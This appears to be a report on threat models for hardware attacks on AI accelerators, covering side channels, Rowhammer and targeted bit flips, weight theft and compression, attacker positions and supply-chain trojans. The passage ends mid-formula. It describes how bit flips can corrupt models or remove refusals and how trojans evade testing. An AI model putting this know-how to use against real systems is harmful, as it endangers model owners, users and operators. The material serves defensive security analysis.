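# Threat models for hardware-level attacks on AI accelerators

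## AI accelerators and how hardware attacks reach them

An AI accelerator is a chip that carries out the arithmetic of neural networks. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), originally designed for computer graphics. Others are Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the neural processing units (NPUs) inside phones and cameras, and field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), whose circuits a customer can rearrange by loading a new configuration. An accelerator mostly multiplies an input by the model's weights (the numbers produced by training), adds up the products and passes the result to the next layer of the network.

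Hardware-level attacks exploit the physical behavior of an AI accelerator, or of the memory and wiring around it. An attacker might measure how much power the chip draws to work out what it is computing, or disturb its memory until a stored number changes. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware*, trace many of these weaknesses to ordinary properties of circuits rather than to design mistakes, so a manufacturer cannot simply remove them. Which weaknesses matter depends on where data is unprotected and who can get near it.

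### The route of a request

A chatbot on a server with one GPU can't answer anything until the server loads the model. According to *InstantInfer* (2026), a proposal for speeding up this step, software usually reads the weights piece by piece from disk into host memory (the DRAM used by the server's CPU) and then copies them into the GPU's own memory. The copy travels over PCIe, the standard connection between a CPU and its add-in cards. Through direct memory access (DMA), the GPU can read and write host memory without the CPU moving each byte. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) notes that the weights then stay unchanged in GPU memory for as long as the service runs, and that the GPU reads them again on every pass through the network.

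When a user's question arrives over the network, the host splits it into tokens (words or pieces of words) and sends them to the GPU over PCIe. The GPU's compute units fetch the weights from memory, run the tokens through the layers and produce the next token. They also store intermediate results for the tokens so far in the KV cache to avoid recomputing those results. Each new token goes back over PCIe to the host, which assembles the reply. When a model is too big for one GPU, it is split across several, which exchange partial results over a separate link (NVLink on NVIDIA's servers).

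Encryption commonly covers the disk and the network, the two ends of this route, but little in between. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) states that on an ordinary server, the prompt, the generated tokens, the KV cache and the weights are all unencrypted in host memory and on the interconnect. Anyone with enough privileges on the machine can read them.

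Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator, closes part of this gap. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, traced how it works on NVIDIA's H100. The CPU keeps the virtual machine's memory encrypted. To send data to the GPU, driver software inside the virtual machine encrypts it and puts it in a staging buffer, an area of host memory that both sides can access. The GPU fetches the data, checks that nobody has altered it and decrypts it into a protected region of its own memory. Results return the same way. However, Gu and colleagues found that most of the bookkeeping around commands to the GPU, though not their contents, stayed unencrypted in the staging buffer.

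Later GPU generations encrypt more of the route. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 left NVLink unprotected, but Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted NVLink traffic on its successor, the Blackwell B200. For the next generation, Rubin, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* page describes protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reports that the rack encrypts every bus.

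Sources disagree about whether GPU memory is encrypted. Data-center GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacks of DRAM inside the chip's package. Jain and colleagues state that both the H100 and Blackwell control who may read HBM but leave its contents unencrypted, because encryption would slow down every access. The earlier *Confidential LLM Inference* said that Blackwell encrypts HBM, but no cloud provider offered the chip in confidential mode at the time. Asad and Grunseid also write that weights stay encrypted in GPU memory, but they list and measure encryption only at PCIe, the command channel and NVLink. For now, it is safer to assume that data in HBM is unencrypted.

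Jain and colleagues say that most inference runs without any of this protection, which they estimate adds roughly 10 to 20% to latency. That obstacle may be shrinking. Asad and Grunseid measured a throughput loss of only 1 to 3% on well-configured B200 servers, although the loss was 30 to 40% with standard software that lacked their adjustments.

### Three settings

The route differs between a rented server and a security camera, and so do the people who can interfere with it.

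| | Data-center GPU | Cloud FPGA | Edge NPU or system-on-chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the chip | A cloud provider, or the AI company itself | A cloud provider | Whoever bought the device |
| Who can touch it | Data-center staff, contractors, intruders | Data-center staff, contractors, intruders | The owner, a thief, a finder |
| Who shares it | Other customers on the same server, sometimes on the same chip | Other customers' circuits, if the provider divides the chip | Other apps on the device |
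| Which memory it uses | HBM; on workstation-class cards GDDR, soldered next to the chip | DRAM on the board; HBM on some models | LPDDR, a low-power DRAM that the CPU uses too |

In a data center, one company often controls the software and another the hardware. The AI company runs its own programs on a rented machine, while the cloud provider owns the server and the links between accelerators. Programs can also share a GPU, either by taking turns or by running at the same time, and customers who each have their own GPU may still share a server.

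Customers load circuits onto an FPGA, rather than programs as they would on a GPU. A hostile customer can therefore use the chip's own logic to build a measuring instrument right beside a victim's design.

Edge devices are the easiest to get hold of. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) lists smart cameras, drones, vehicles and sensors as examples that outsiders can often reach physically. The chips in edge devices usually combine a CPU and an accelerator that share memory. *SoK* (Wang, Huang and colleagues), a survey of 51 designs for protecting accelerators, judges that a compromised operating system can access a running task more easily on these chips than on a GPU with its own memory. *UMLoad* (2026) describes how common software on shared-memory chips still reads the model file into memory and then copies the weights into a separate area for the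 GPU, so the same DRAM can hold them twice.

### How the attacks work

A transistor draws current when it switches, and how many transistors switch at a given instant depends on the numbers passing through the circuit. The chip's power consumption therefore depends on its data, and so does the electromagnetic field that the current creates. Timing can also reveal data if some inputs take longer to process than others. These by-products are called side channels. In the simplest case, an attacker recognizes the stages of the computation from the shape of a power recording. In correlation power analysis, the attacker guesses a secret value, calculates how much power the circuit would draw for a series of known inputs if the guess were right, and compares these predictions with measurements. The guess whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the secret.

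Some side channels require no probe. Two programs that compete for the same resource slow each other down, so the owner of one can learn about the other by timing their own program. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (Song, Cao and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this between customers on separate GPUs whose traffic passes through the same server memory controller.

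Fault injection means causing errors on purpose. In a digital circuit, each signal has to reach its destination before the next clock tick. An attacker can make signals arrive too late by briefly lowering the supply voltage, which slows them, or by shortening a clock cycle. The circuit may then store a wrong value. Electromagnetic pulses and lasers can also flip stored bits directly. Lee and colleagues note that some of these attacks work remotely, because a customer on a shared FPGA can load a circuit that disturbs the power supply of neighboring circuits.

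Rowhammer is a way to cause memory faults using only software. DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors form rows. The charge leaks away, so the memory has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading a bit activates its whole row, which slightly disturbs the charge in neighboring rows. A program that activates one row often enough between refreshes can flip a bit in a neighboring row that it has no permission to write. The problem gets worse as manufacturers shrink the memory cells, according to *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026). A flipped bit in a model's weights alters the model, while one in a page table, which records what memory belongs to which program, can expose other people's data, as *GPUBreach* showed on a GPU.

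Memory outside the chip's package connects to the chip through a bus, a set of wires on the circuit board. Someone who can reach those wires can record or alter the traffic, for instance with an interposer, a small board that fits between a memory module and its slot. Encrypting the contents does not entirely solve this, because the address, time and direction (read or write) of each access may stay visible. In a neural network, one layer's output is the next layer's input, so, as Lee and colleagues explain, a new layer has begun when the chip starts reading an area it has just written. The size of that area shows how much data passes between the two layers. HBM has no such wires outside the package, so some threat models trust it as much as the chip itself.

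Finally, attackers can read data that was never erased from memory. Freeing memory normally just marks it as available, and the old contents stay until something overwrites them. If a system gives that memory to another customer without clearing it, the new customer can read what the previous one left. Switching off the power does not erase DRAM immediately, because it keeps its charge for a while, and for longer when it is cold. In a cold-boot attack, someone restarts the machine abnormally, or moves the memory to another machine, and reads what remains. The H100 in confidential mode wipes its memory during a reset, before other devices can access it again. Wiping takes time, but on chips where the CPU and GPU share memory, *UMLoad* estimates that the GPU can do it 2.5 to 6.4 times faster than the CPU.

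### Four common protections

Error-correcting code (ECC) stores a few check bits alongside each block of memory. The common kind corrects one flipped bit per block and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. Researchers have produced Rowhammer flips in CPU memory with ECC, so it makes the attack harder but doesn't rule it out. Lin and colleagues report that ECC on GPUs with GDDR memory reduces speed by up to 10% and capacity by 6%, and they found two cloud providers renting out such cards with ECC off by default.

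The IOMMU sits between devices and host memory. It translates every address that a device requests and blocks requests for pages that system software has not assigned to that device, so a hijacked GPU cannot read all of the host's memory. The GPU still needs access to some pages to work, and an attacker can use these to reach the host. Lin and colleagues took over the host by corrupting driver data that the GPU had permission to write.

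Confidential computing relies on an isolated area called a trusted execution environment (TEE). In the version that Asad and Grunseid tested, the hardware encrypts the customer's memory with keys the operator never holds, detects tampering with that memory, and gives outsiders evidence of what software is running.

Producing that evidence is called attestation. NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each H100 during manufacture. The GPU derives a second key from this key and its firmware, then uses the second key to sign a report containing cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and configuration. Before it trusts the GPU, the customer's software checks that the signature traces back to NVIDIA and that the fingerprints match published reference values. The report contains no information about who has physical access to the server.

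### How accelerators differ from cryptographic chips

Researchers developed many of these attacks on cryptographic chips, where the secret is a key of 128 or 256 bits. A language model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each holds 112 billion bits, over 400 million times as many as a 256-bit key. An attacker who has to repeat the measurement and analysis for each weight will recover only a small fraction of the model.

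Parallelism makes each of those rounds harder. Suppose *N* arithmetic units run at once and each adds an equal, independent amount of variation to the chip's power draw. The correlation between the total power draw and any one unit's activity is then 1/√*N*. The number of measurements an attacker needs grows roughly with the inverse square of the correlation, so it grows roughly in proportion to *N*. With 1,000 units, the correlation is about 0.03, and the attacker needs about a thousand times as many measurements as for a single unit. Real chips don't fit these assumptions exactly, but more parallelism still means the attacker needs more measurements.

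Timing also gives an attacker little help in reading individual weights. The accelerators that Lee and colleagues survey follow a fixed schedule without branches that depend on data, so a multiplication takes the same number of cycles whatever the numbers are. Mohammadi and colleagues call deep learning workloads dynamic and irregular, but their survey also covers general-purpose chips and shared systems. There, compilers, scheduling and changes in numerical precision add noise, which also makes individual weights hard to read.

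A bigger layer still generally takes more cycles, moves more data and draws power for longer, and a fixed schedule repeats this pattern from one request to the next. This explains why many attacks aim to recover a model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) or the category of an input, rather than individual weights. That information can be enough to harm some victims. Lee and colleagues give the example of a medical model, where the category may be a diagnosis.

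Neural networks also tolerate a good deal of random noise, whereas one wrong bit in a cryptographic key spoils every operation that uses it. The damage to a network depends largely on which bit flips. In a weight of 0.5, stored as a standard 32-bit floating-point number, flipping the lowest bit changes the value by about 0.00000006, while flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. An attacker who knows the model can search for the most harmful bits. Lee and colleagues cite work in which 10 to 20 well-chosen flips reduced a network to random guessing.

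That search requires knowledge that someone attacking a cryptographic chip already has, because such chips usually run a public standard. Neural networks vary in architecture, numerical precision and much else, so an attacker who knows nothing about the network has to discover these details first.

### The parts of a threat model

A threat model describes what someone wants to protect, which attackers they expect, what those attackers can do, and what the model excludes. For accelerators, Lee and colleagues also consider the attacker's prior knowledge of the AI model a key component. The example below is for a company that runs its own AI model on a rented H100 with confidential computing. It condenses the threat model of Gu and colleagues and adds a line on prior knowledge.

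- Protected: the confidentiality and integrity of weights, prompts and outputs while in use.
- Attacker position: control of the host software, and physical access to the server.
- Abilities: reading and altering PCIe traffic, updating the GPU's firmware, moving the GPU from one virtual machine to another.
- Prior knowledge: the model's architecture, but not its weights.
- Excluded: denial of service, and opening the chip's package to probe the HBM.

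Gu and colleagues exclude HBM probing from their threat model because modern packaging makes it difficult and likely to destroy the chip. Jain and colleagues include it, and conclude that an attacker with physical access could still recover weights from a GPU in confidential mode. Both groups accept that data in HBM is unencrypted while the GPU works on it, but they differ on how capable an attacker to expect. On the evidence they offer, Gu and colleagues' exclusion looks reasonable for most companies, because the physical attack that Jain and colleagues cite as a demonstration read unencrypted PCIe traffic, not HBM.

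Other assumptions are easier to settle because operators can check them on their own machines. Lin and colleagues' Rowhammer attack requires ECC to be off, and Song and colleagues' timing attack requires both customers' traffic to pass through the same memory controller.

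## What the attacker wants: weights, inputs or wrong results

Security engineers usually divide an attacker's goals into breaches of confidentiality (learning secrets), integrity (corrupting data or results) and availability (stopping the service). Lee and colleagues apply this division to accelerators, as does *Secure eFPGA-Enabled Edge LLM Inference* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for protecting chips that run language models. The goals below are narrower because this division is too coarse for a threat model. Copying a prompt and copying a trillion weights both breach confidentiality, but the prompt is a few kilobytes and the weights are about a terabyte.

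| Type | Goal | What is enough | Who might want it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Exact weights | Nearly all the weights, at close to full precision | A rival developer, a state |
| | Working copy | A model that does the same tasks about as well | A rival developer |
| | Architecture | The number, type and size of the layers | A rival, or someone preparing another attack |
| | Inputs and outputs | One conversation, or just its subject | A spy, a blackmailer |
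| | Training-data membership | Yes or no for one record | An insurer, an author |
| Integrity | Ruined accuracy | Errors on most inputs | A saboteur |
| | Chosen wrong output | One false answer to one kind of input | A fraudster, a propagandist |
| | Weakened safety behavior | Answers to requests the model should refuse | Someone seeking dangerous help |
| | Control of the host | The ability to run commands on the server | Anyone with a further goal |
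| | False attestation | A signed report that wrongly vouches for a machine | A dishonest operator |
| Availability | Outage or slowdown | Late answers, or none | An extortionist, a saboteur |

### Exact theft and working copies

An attacker can steal a model's weights or, without learning them, build another model that behaves like it. Potluri and Koushanfar (2024), in *Model Reverse Engineering Threats for Neural Network Hardware*, define these goals mathematically. In exact extraction, the attacker tries to minimize max|θ − θ̂|, the largest difference between any weight in the victim's model (θ) and its counterpart in the copy (θ̂). The other two goals concern only the models' outputs. A high-accuracy copy's output *f̂*(*x*) is close to the victim's output *f*(*x*) when the input *x* comes from the victim's training data. A high-fidelity copy gives the same output as the victim on every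 input, including unusual ones.

An attacker who wants a cheap competing product needs an accurate copy of the victim model, while one who wants to find inputs that fool the victim needs fidelity, because the copy has to reproduce the victim's mistakes. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026), a paper on protecting sensitive data in machine learning, notes that a faithful copy of an inaccurate model is also inaccurate. A fidelity score means little without the number of queries the attacker was allowed, which was 500 in that paper's experiments.

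An attacker may build a working copy of a model without attacking the hardware. In distillation, a developer trains one model on another model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three other AI laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) did this to its Claude models without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. An attacker can also try to copy a single skill, which *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) treats as a separate category. No protection inside the chip would stop either attack, because the attacker uses only answers that the service gives to any customer.

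Exact weights are still worth stealing. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) note that models trained on another model's answers typically perform significantly worse than the original. Someone who has the weights can also run the model without its developer's filters and monitoring.

### Architecture, inputs and membership

Potluri and Koushanfar found that 81% of the work they surveyed on attacks and defenses concerned model architecture, and only 19% concerned weights. For physical side channels, they attribute this focus to parallelism.

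The value of an architecture varies widely. It may reveal a design idea, and some valuable ideas fit in a few lines of code or a short conversation, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the US research organization RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). However, if a company runs an openly published model, the list of layers is already public. Some attackers want the architecture only as a step toward training a substitute or measuring the weights. Das and colleagues also count the chip's microcode and scheduling rules as secrets, and the victim of their theft is the chip's designer rather than the AI company.

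Theft of inputs and outputs mainly harms users. A prompt may contain a diagnosis, a contract or source code, and a single prompt may be enough for blackmail. The KV cache holds the same conversation in a bulkier form, so Das and colleagues list it as a secret alongside the weights. The attacker's main difficulty is timing. Weights don't change, so an attacker can measure them many times and average out the noise, but a user normally sends a prompt once, and the attacker has to capture it while the chip is processing it or before something overwrites the cache.

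The smallest target is membership, a single bit of information about whether a particular record was in the training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was included reveals their diagnosis. GATEBLEED, an attack that times a processor's built-in AI unit, can target this information. The attacker must already have the record, and the result is only a guess. Suppose a test is right 90% of the time, and 100 of 10,000 candidate records were in the training data. The test flags 90 of those 100, but also 990 of the other 9,900, so only about 8% of the flagged records are members. The test would be much more useful to an attacker who already had good reason to suspect that a particular record was included.

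### How long a leak takes

Dividing a target's size by the leak's speed gives a quick check on whether an attack could achieve its goal. The speeds in this table are round numbers for illustration, not measurements.

| Target | Size | At 1 kB/s | At 1 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion weights of one byte each | 1 TB | 32 years | 12 days |
| The same weights, compressed to one bit each | 125 GB | 4 years | 35 hours |
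| 7 billion weights of two bytes each | 14 GB | 5 months | 4 hours |
| A list of layers | 10 kB | 10 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| A prompt of about 1,000 words | 6 kB | 6 seconds | 0.006 seconds |

The compressed row is included because an attacker can discard most of the bits in the weights. Brown and colleagues estimate that an attacker could shrink weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss, given some retraining afterward. That factor is relative to the usual 16 bits per weight, so it is half as large for one-byte weights. The evidence is strongest at the lower end of the range. They tested roughly 16-fold compression on a model with 1.5 billion weights, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a standard exam. For a model with 70 billion weights, they infer from how closely the compressed weights matched the originals that a much higher factor may be possible.

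The thief ends up with a working copy, but making it still requires access to the weights. Brown and colleagues assume an attacker who has already broken into the server and can read the weights unencrypted. An attacker who measures weights one at a time with a power probe gains much less from compression, because measuring is the slow part.

A slower theft also gives the defender more time to notice. Brown and colleagues assume a fixed probability *p* of detection each day, so a theft lasting *T* days goes unnoticed with probability (1 − *p*)^*T*. If *p* is 1%, a 35-hour theft succeeds 99% of the time, a 12-day theft 89%, and a 4-year theft almost never.

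Anthropic uses the size of its weights as a defense. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights. This kind of limit does little to protect prompts or a list of a model's layers, which are small enough to pass as ordinary traffic. It also doesn't stop an insider from walking out with a drive, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their threat model.

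### Wrong results

An attacker who can choose which bit to flip may need only one flip to ruin a model. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) searched seven language models with 1.7 to 14 billion weights. In the 16-bit version of every model, it found single bits that reduced the model's score on two standard tests to zero when flipped. Random flips are much less reliable. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) reports 500 trials that each flipped three in every 10,000 weight bits of a small language model at random. The model collapsed in only 26 of them. The researchers examined some of these collapses and found single bits that could cause the damage alone.

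An operator can easily notice gibberish and fix it by reloading the weights from disk. Subtler damage may last longer. In *SilentStriker* (2025), 50 chosen bit flips cut the accuracy of a model with 32 billion weights to below 10% on several tests, while its sentences stayed fluent.

Making a model give a specific wrong answer requires more precision. In *TFL*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2026) flipped one bit to make a model with 8 billion weights name William Henry Harrison, the ninth US president, as the first. The model still solved 84% of a set of school math problems. Getting it to answer "Sakiko", a name with no connection to the question, took eight flips, and the math score fell to 68%. The plausible wrong answer therefore took fewer flips and was harder to spot. However, the experiment covered only two target questions, and the researchers flipped the bits in ordinary CPU memory rather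 than an accelerator's.

The same paper cites work in which fewer than 25 bit flips made a language model produce harmful content it would normally refuse to write. This goal only makes sense for an attacker who cannot retrain the model, because anyone who has downloaded open weights can train the refusals away without attacking the hardware.

In both papers, Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the weights. An open model's weights are public, but the attacker would have to steal a secret model's weights before corrupting them this precisely.

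### Why one bit can matter

Crude damage requires no such knowledge, because of how computers store fractions. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has one sign bit *s*, five exponent bits that encode a number *e*, and ten fraction bits that encode a number *m*. For ordinary numbers, its value is

(−1)^*s* × 2^(*e* − 15) × (1 + *m*/1024).

A weight of 0.5, or 2^(−1), has the exponent bits 01110 (14 in decimal) and a fraction of zero. Flipping the top exponent bit changes the exponent to 11110 (30) and the weight to 2^15, or 32,768. *SBFA* uses this example and adds that flipping the sign bit instead would give −0.5.

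The top exponent bit adds 16 to the exponent, so flipping it from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which usually includes almost all of them. Since a layer adds up products of weights and inputs, one product that is 65,536 times too large can outweigh all the others. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports that one such flip on a GPU cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to about 0.1%, while flips among the fraction bits made almost no difference.

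Many models store weights as 8-bit integers (INT8) instead, which stay between −128 and 127 whichever bits flip. This limits the damage from a flip but doesn't prevent it. In *SBFA*, one flip in the INT8 weights pushed accuracy below chance in 11 of 14 combinations of model and test. Such models also depend on scaling factors, each of which multiplies a whole group of weights. Das and colleagues warn that one flipped bit in a scaling factor can do widespread damage.

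### Availability

Whoever runs a server can switch it off, so no chip can guarantee a customer continued service. That is a good reason to exclude denial of service from a threat model for confidential computing, as Gu and colleagues do. A carmaker can't exclude it because, as Lee and colleagues point out, a late decision in autonomous driving can cause physical harm. On battery-powered devices, an attacker can also cause an outage by draining the battery.

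For a chatbot, the harm depends mostly on how long the outage lasts. Restarting the service reloads the weights and undoes any bit flips, but an attacker who still has access can flip the bits again.

### How goals change the value of an attack

How serious an attack is depends on what the attacker wants. If a clinic runs an openly published model on a rented GPU, an attacker gains nothing by recovering the weights but may learn a patient's diagnosis by reading a single prompt. If a company keeps its model secret and handles no sensitive inputs, the weights are the more valuable target. Flipping a top exponent bit can make a model output gibberish, which suits a saboteur who wants an outage but not a fraudster who wants one loan application approved, because the bank would notice.

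Some attacks on integrity also breach confidentiality. Lin and colleagues, for example, used a page-table flip to read the GPU's entire memory. They reported that copying the card's 48 GB would take just over ten seconds. At that speed, the size of the weights does not protect them from being read, though the attacker may still have to move them off-site.

Attackers can also use faults to infer stored values. Potluri and Koushanfar describe an attack that uses a laser to force stored bits to 1. If the model's output changes, the bit must have been 0, and if it doesn't, the bit was probably already 1.

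A customer who believes a false attestation will send weights and prompts to a machine where the operator can read them, even though the attestation doesn't alter the model. Classifying Rowhammer or forged attestations only as integrity attacks therefore understates their danger. A threat model should also record what the attacker could do next.

### Why "model theft" is too vague

A table of security controls published by RAND recommends encrypting the weights and restricting access to them as a remedy for "Model Theft", "Model Stealing Attack" and "Model Extraction", three categories borrowed from other organizations. Encryption helps against someone who copies the file. But *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes model extraction as an attack that requires only the ability to send inputs and receive predictions, which encrypting the weights doesn't prevent.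 *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* goes further and says that stealing the file isn't extraction.

Suppose a company's threat model requires only that its accelerators prevent model theft. The hardware team encrypts the memory and considers the requirement met. A tester then works out the layer sizes from memory traffic and reports that the model has been stolen. Meanwhile, a rival trains a copy on the answers from the company's public service. Nobody can say whether the accelerators met the requirement, because the company never defined what counts as the model.

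A better goal would specify the target, the amount, the time and the attacker. For example, it could require that someone who controls the host software cannot copy more than 1% of the weights in 90 days. For a terabyte of weights, 1% is 10 GB, so all the leaks open to that attacker must together stay below about 1.3 kB/s, which a tester can check. The same 10 GB could hold more than 1.6 million prompts of 6 kB each, so the company needs a separate, much stricter goal for prompts.

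## Where the attacker stands and what the attacker can spend

A limit of 1% of the weights in 90 days is useful only if the threat model specifies which attacker it applies to. Attackers differ in position (the access they start with) and resources (the people, time and money they can use).

### Six positions

| Position | Can observe | Can change | How someone gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | Answers, and how long they take | The inputs | Opens an account |
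| Co-tenant | Delays on shared parts, some counters and sensors, memory that nobody cleared | The load on shared parts, and sometimes nearby memory or the supply voltage | Rents space on the same machine or chip |
| Controller of the host software | Everything unencrypted in host memory, and the size and timing of the rest | Drivers, memory addresses, the order of tasks, commands to the accelerator | Operates the server, or breaks into its operating system |
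| Person with physical access to a server | Traffic on exposed wires, power use, electromagnetic radiation | That traffic, the power supply, the parts plugged into the server | Works at the site, or breaks in |
| Device holder | The same, for as long as they like, and the inside of the chip | Almost anything, if they don't mind breaking the device | Buys, steals or finds the device |
| Supplier | The design, and anything a hidden circuit sends out | The circuit itself, before delivery | Designs, makes or ships part of the chip |

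A position describes access rather than a person, so a cloud provider employee who both administers and repairs a server holds two positions.

Users who can only send queries can do more than copy a model. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes attackers who send repeated queries to map the categories a model uses, and others who craft inputs that need so much computation that the service slows down for everyone.

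A co-tenant only has to rent computing time, but the provider decides which machine each customer gets. A threat model that starts with a co-tenant therefore assumes the attacker is already sharing a machine with the victim. That attacker may not need a probe to measure power. Lee and colleagues cite attacks that read power consumption through a software interface meant for monitoring.

An attacker who controls the host software can read memory, and Wang and colleagues describe how such an attacker can also run tasks in the wrong order, repeat old ones or stop them early. The attacker can also give the protected software false information, such as a wrong address, so that it protects the wrong area of memory. In another attack, the host sends the task to a software imitation of the accelerator, where the attacker can watch it run. Attestation helps against this because an imitation has no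 key that traces back to the manufacturer.

People with physical access to a server can make many of the same measurements as device holders, but a technician has limited time and usually has to leave the server working, whereas a device holder can ruin several chips while practicing. Lee and colleagues cite work in which researchers removed a chip's layers, photographed them and recovered the entire design. The photographs show the circuits but not the weights that pass through them. Device holders may also be able to preserve data in a chip's internal memory after the power is off, although researchers have demonstrated this only on general-purpose processors.

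The positions that count as hostile depend on who writes the threat model. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centers: users want privacy for their data, model owners want to protect their weights, and operators want protection from customers' malicious code. A model owner would therefore treat the cloud operator as a possible attacker, even though the operator sees itself as a possible victim.

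### How published classifications compare

Published classifications of attacks on accelerators rarely start from the attacker's position. Lee and colleagues sort attacks by which hardware the victim can still trust. In their mildest scenario, the attacker can reach only parts outside the chip, such as DRAM and the memory bus. In a more serious one, the attacker can measure or disturb the chip itself. In the worst, the chip contains a hardware trojan, a malicious circuit added before delivery. This order helps a designer decide which parts to protect, but not which attackers to protect them from. For example, a co-tenant who uses Rowhammer and an intruder with a laser both attack memory outside the chip, but restricting physical access stops only the intruder.

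Lee and colleagues also exclude attackers who control the host, since they can take data from host memory without attacking the accelerator. That is true of an ordinary server, but a customer who uses confidential computing wants to keep out the host's operator.

Wang and colleagues start from that case and sort 16 kinds of attack by stage and target. Six take place before or after the computation, while the data is in host memory, and ten take place during it. The target may be the task (its code, data and page tables), the environment (drivers, control registers and the hardware), or authenticity, meaning whether the task and the accelerator are the ones the customer intended. Sorting by stage is useful because an attacker's chances of success change as the data moves. For example, a compromised operating system has more trouble attacking a task once it has moved to a GPU's separate memory.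 None of the 16 involves a customer who only sends queries, or a chip that was already malicious when it left the factory.

Guo and Tomlinson list 14 threats and challenges without classifying them, mixing attackers (insiders), techniques (malicious prompts) and circumstances (the size of AI data centers). Accelerators have a short entry of their own, with leftover memory and Rowhammer as examples. The draft leaves the site perimeter, the supply chain and personnel to a separate project, though it names insiders and hardware suppliers as threats. It was open for comment until September 25, 2026, so later versions may differ.

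The draft includes silent data corruption, in which a chip with a manufacturing defect calculates wrong results without reporting an error. There is no attacker, but a threat model should mention it because an operator who sees a wrong result may otherwise assume that someone tampered with the chip. The draft also counts autonomous AI agents as insiders. An agent with an administrator's permissions starts with control of the host software, no matter who gives it instructions.

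None of these three approaches covers all six positions.

| Position | By trusted hardware | By stage and target | NIST's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query-only user | No | No | Yes |
| Co-tenant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Controller of the host software | Set aside | Yes, in most detail | Yes |
| Person with physical access to a server | Yes | Yes | Partly: insiders, but not site security |
| Device holder | Yes | Yes | No, data centers only |
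| Supplier | Yes | No | Named, but mostly left to a separate project |

Another option is to sort attacks by mechanism. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues) divides them into data manipulation, model manipulation, side channels and physical attacks. Its table has a single entry for power analysis, which covers both an attacker with a physical probe and one renting part of an FPGA shared with the victim. The paper notes that methods vary with the attacker's access, but its categories don't record that access. Anyone using the table in a threat model would have to add the attacker's position to every row.

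### Suppliers and hardware trojans

Many companies handle an accelerator before its buyer does. Cyberagentur's *OevIT Vorstudien Los 4 Lieferketten* (2023), a study for Germany's cybersecurity research agency, lists the owners of ready-made circuit designs, outside design houses, the foundry that manufactures the chip, the assembly plant that packages it, and the equipment maker that builds it into a product. Any of them could in principle add a trojan.

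A trojan typically has a trigger, which determines when it acts, and a payload, which does the damage. According to Lee and colleagues, payloads can leak information, produce faulty results or drain a device's battery. Trojans get through factory tests because they are inactive most of the time. If one particular 64-bit value activates the trojan, a tester trying a billion random values a second would need about 585 years, on average, to find it. With a 32-bit trigger, the same test would take about four seconds, so the attacker would need another way to hide a trojan with a short trigger.

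Researchers usually place the attacker at the foundry or a design house. *HAMLOCK* (2025), which divides an attack between an AI model and the chip that runs it, assumes someone there who can edit the netlist (the list of the chip's components and connections) or the layout (the geometric plan for manufacturing it). The added circuit, called a trojan, must be small enough that its effect on area, speed and power can't be distinguished from the normal differences between chips. The trojan in *HAMLOCK* meets this condition fairly easily because it only compares a few bits.

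Under the same threat model, the attacker also has access to the whole hardware and software stack and to a few sample inputs. A vendor that builds a specialized accelerator for one customer might well have all this. A foundry that makes general-purpose GPUs usually won't know which models its chips will run, so it is less likely to be able to attack a chosen model this way.

*FINN-Tro* (2026) shows that an attacker can insert a trojan without help from anyone at a factory. FINN is a software toolchain that turns a neural network into a design for an FPGA. The attack adds malicious logic while the toolchain generates code for the network's last layer, and it doesn't change the original model or its weights. A counter triggers the trojan, which then alters or swaps the network's output scores. In a test on a real FPGA board, the trojan reduced accuracy as intended while speed stayed close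 to normal, and none of the checks in the design process caught it. The attacker needs access to a software tool, which is much easier to get than access to a production line. The victim can also recover more easily than the buyer of a sabotaged chip, because an FPGA can load a clean design.

### A chip that wears out early

A malicious supplier may not need to add a circuit. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (Heidary and Joardar, 2026) proposes rewiring the adders inside a chip's multipliers. Because *A* + *B* = *B* + *A*, swapping two of an adder's inputs doesn't change the sum, but it does change which transistors are under electrical stress.

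The stress affects PMOS transistors, one of the two types in most digital chips. While the input to such a transistor is 0, its threshold voltage (the voltage it needs in order to switch) creeps upward. After time *t*, the threshold is

*V*(*t*) = *V*(0) + |Δ*V*(*t*)|,

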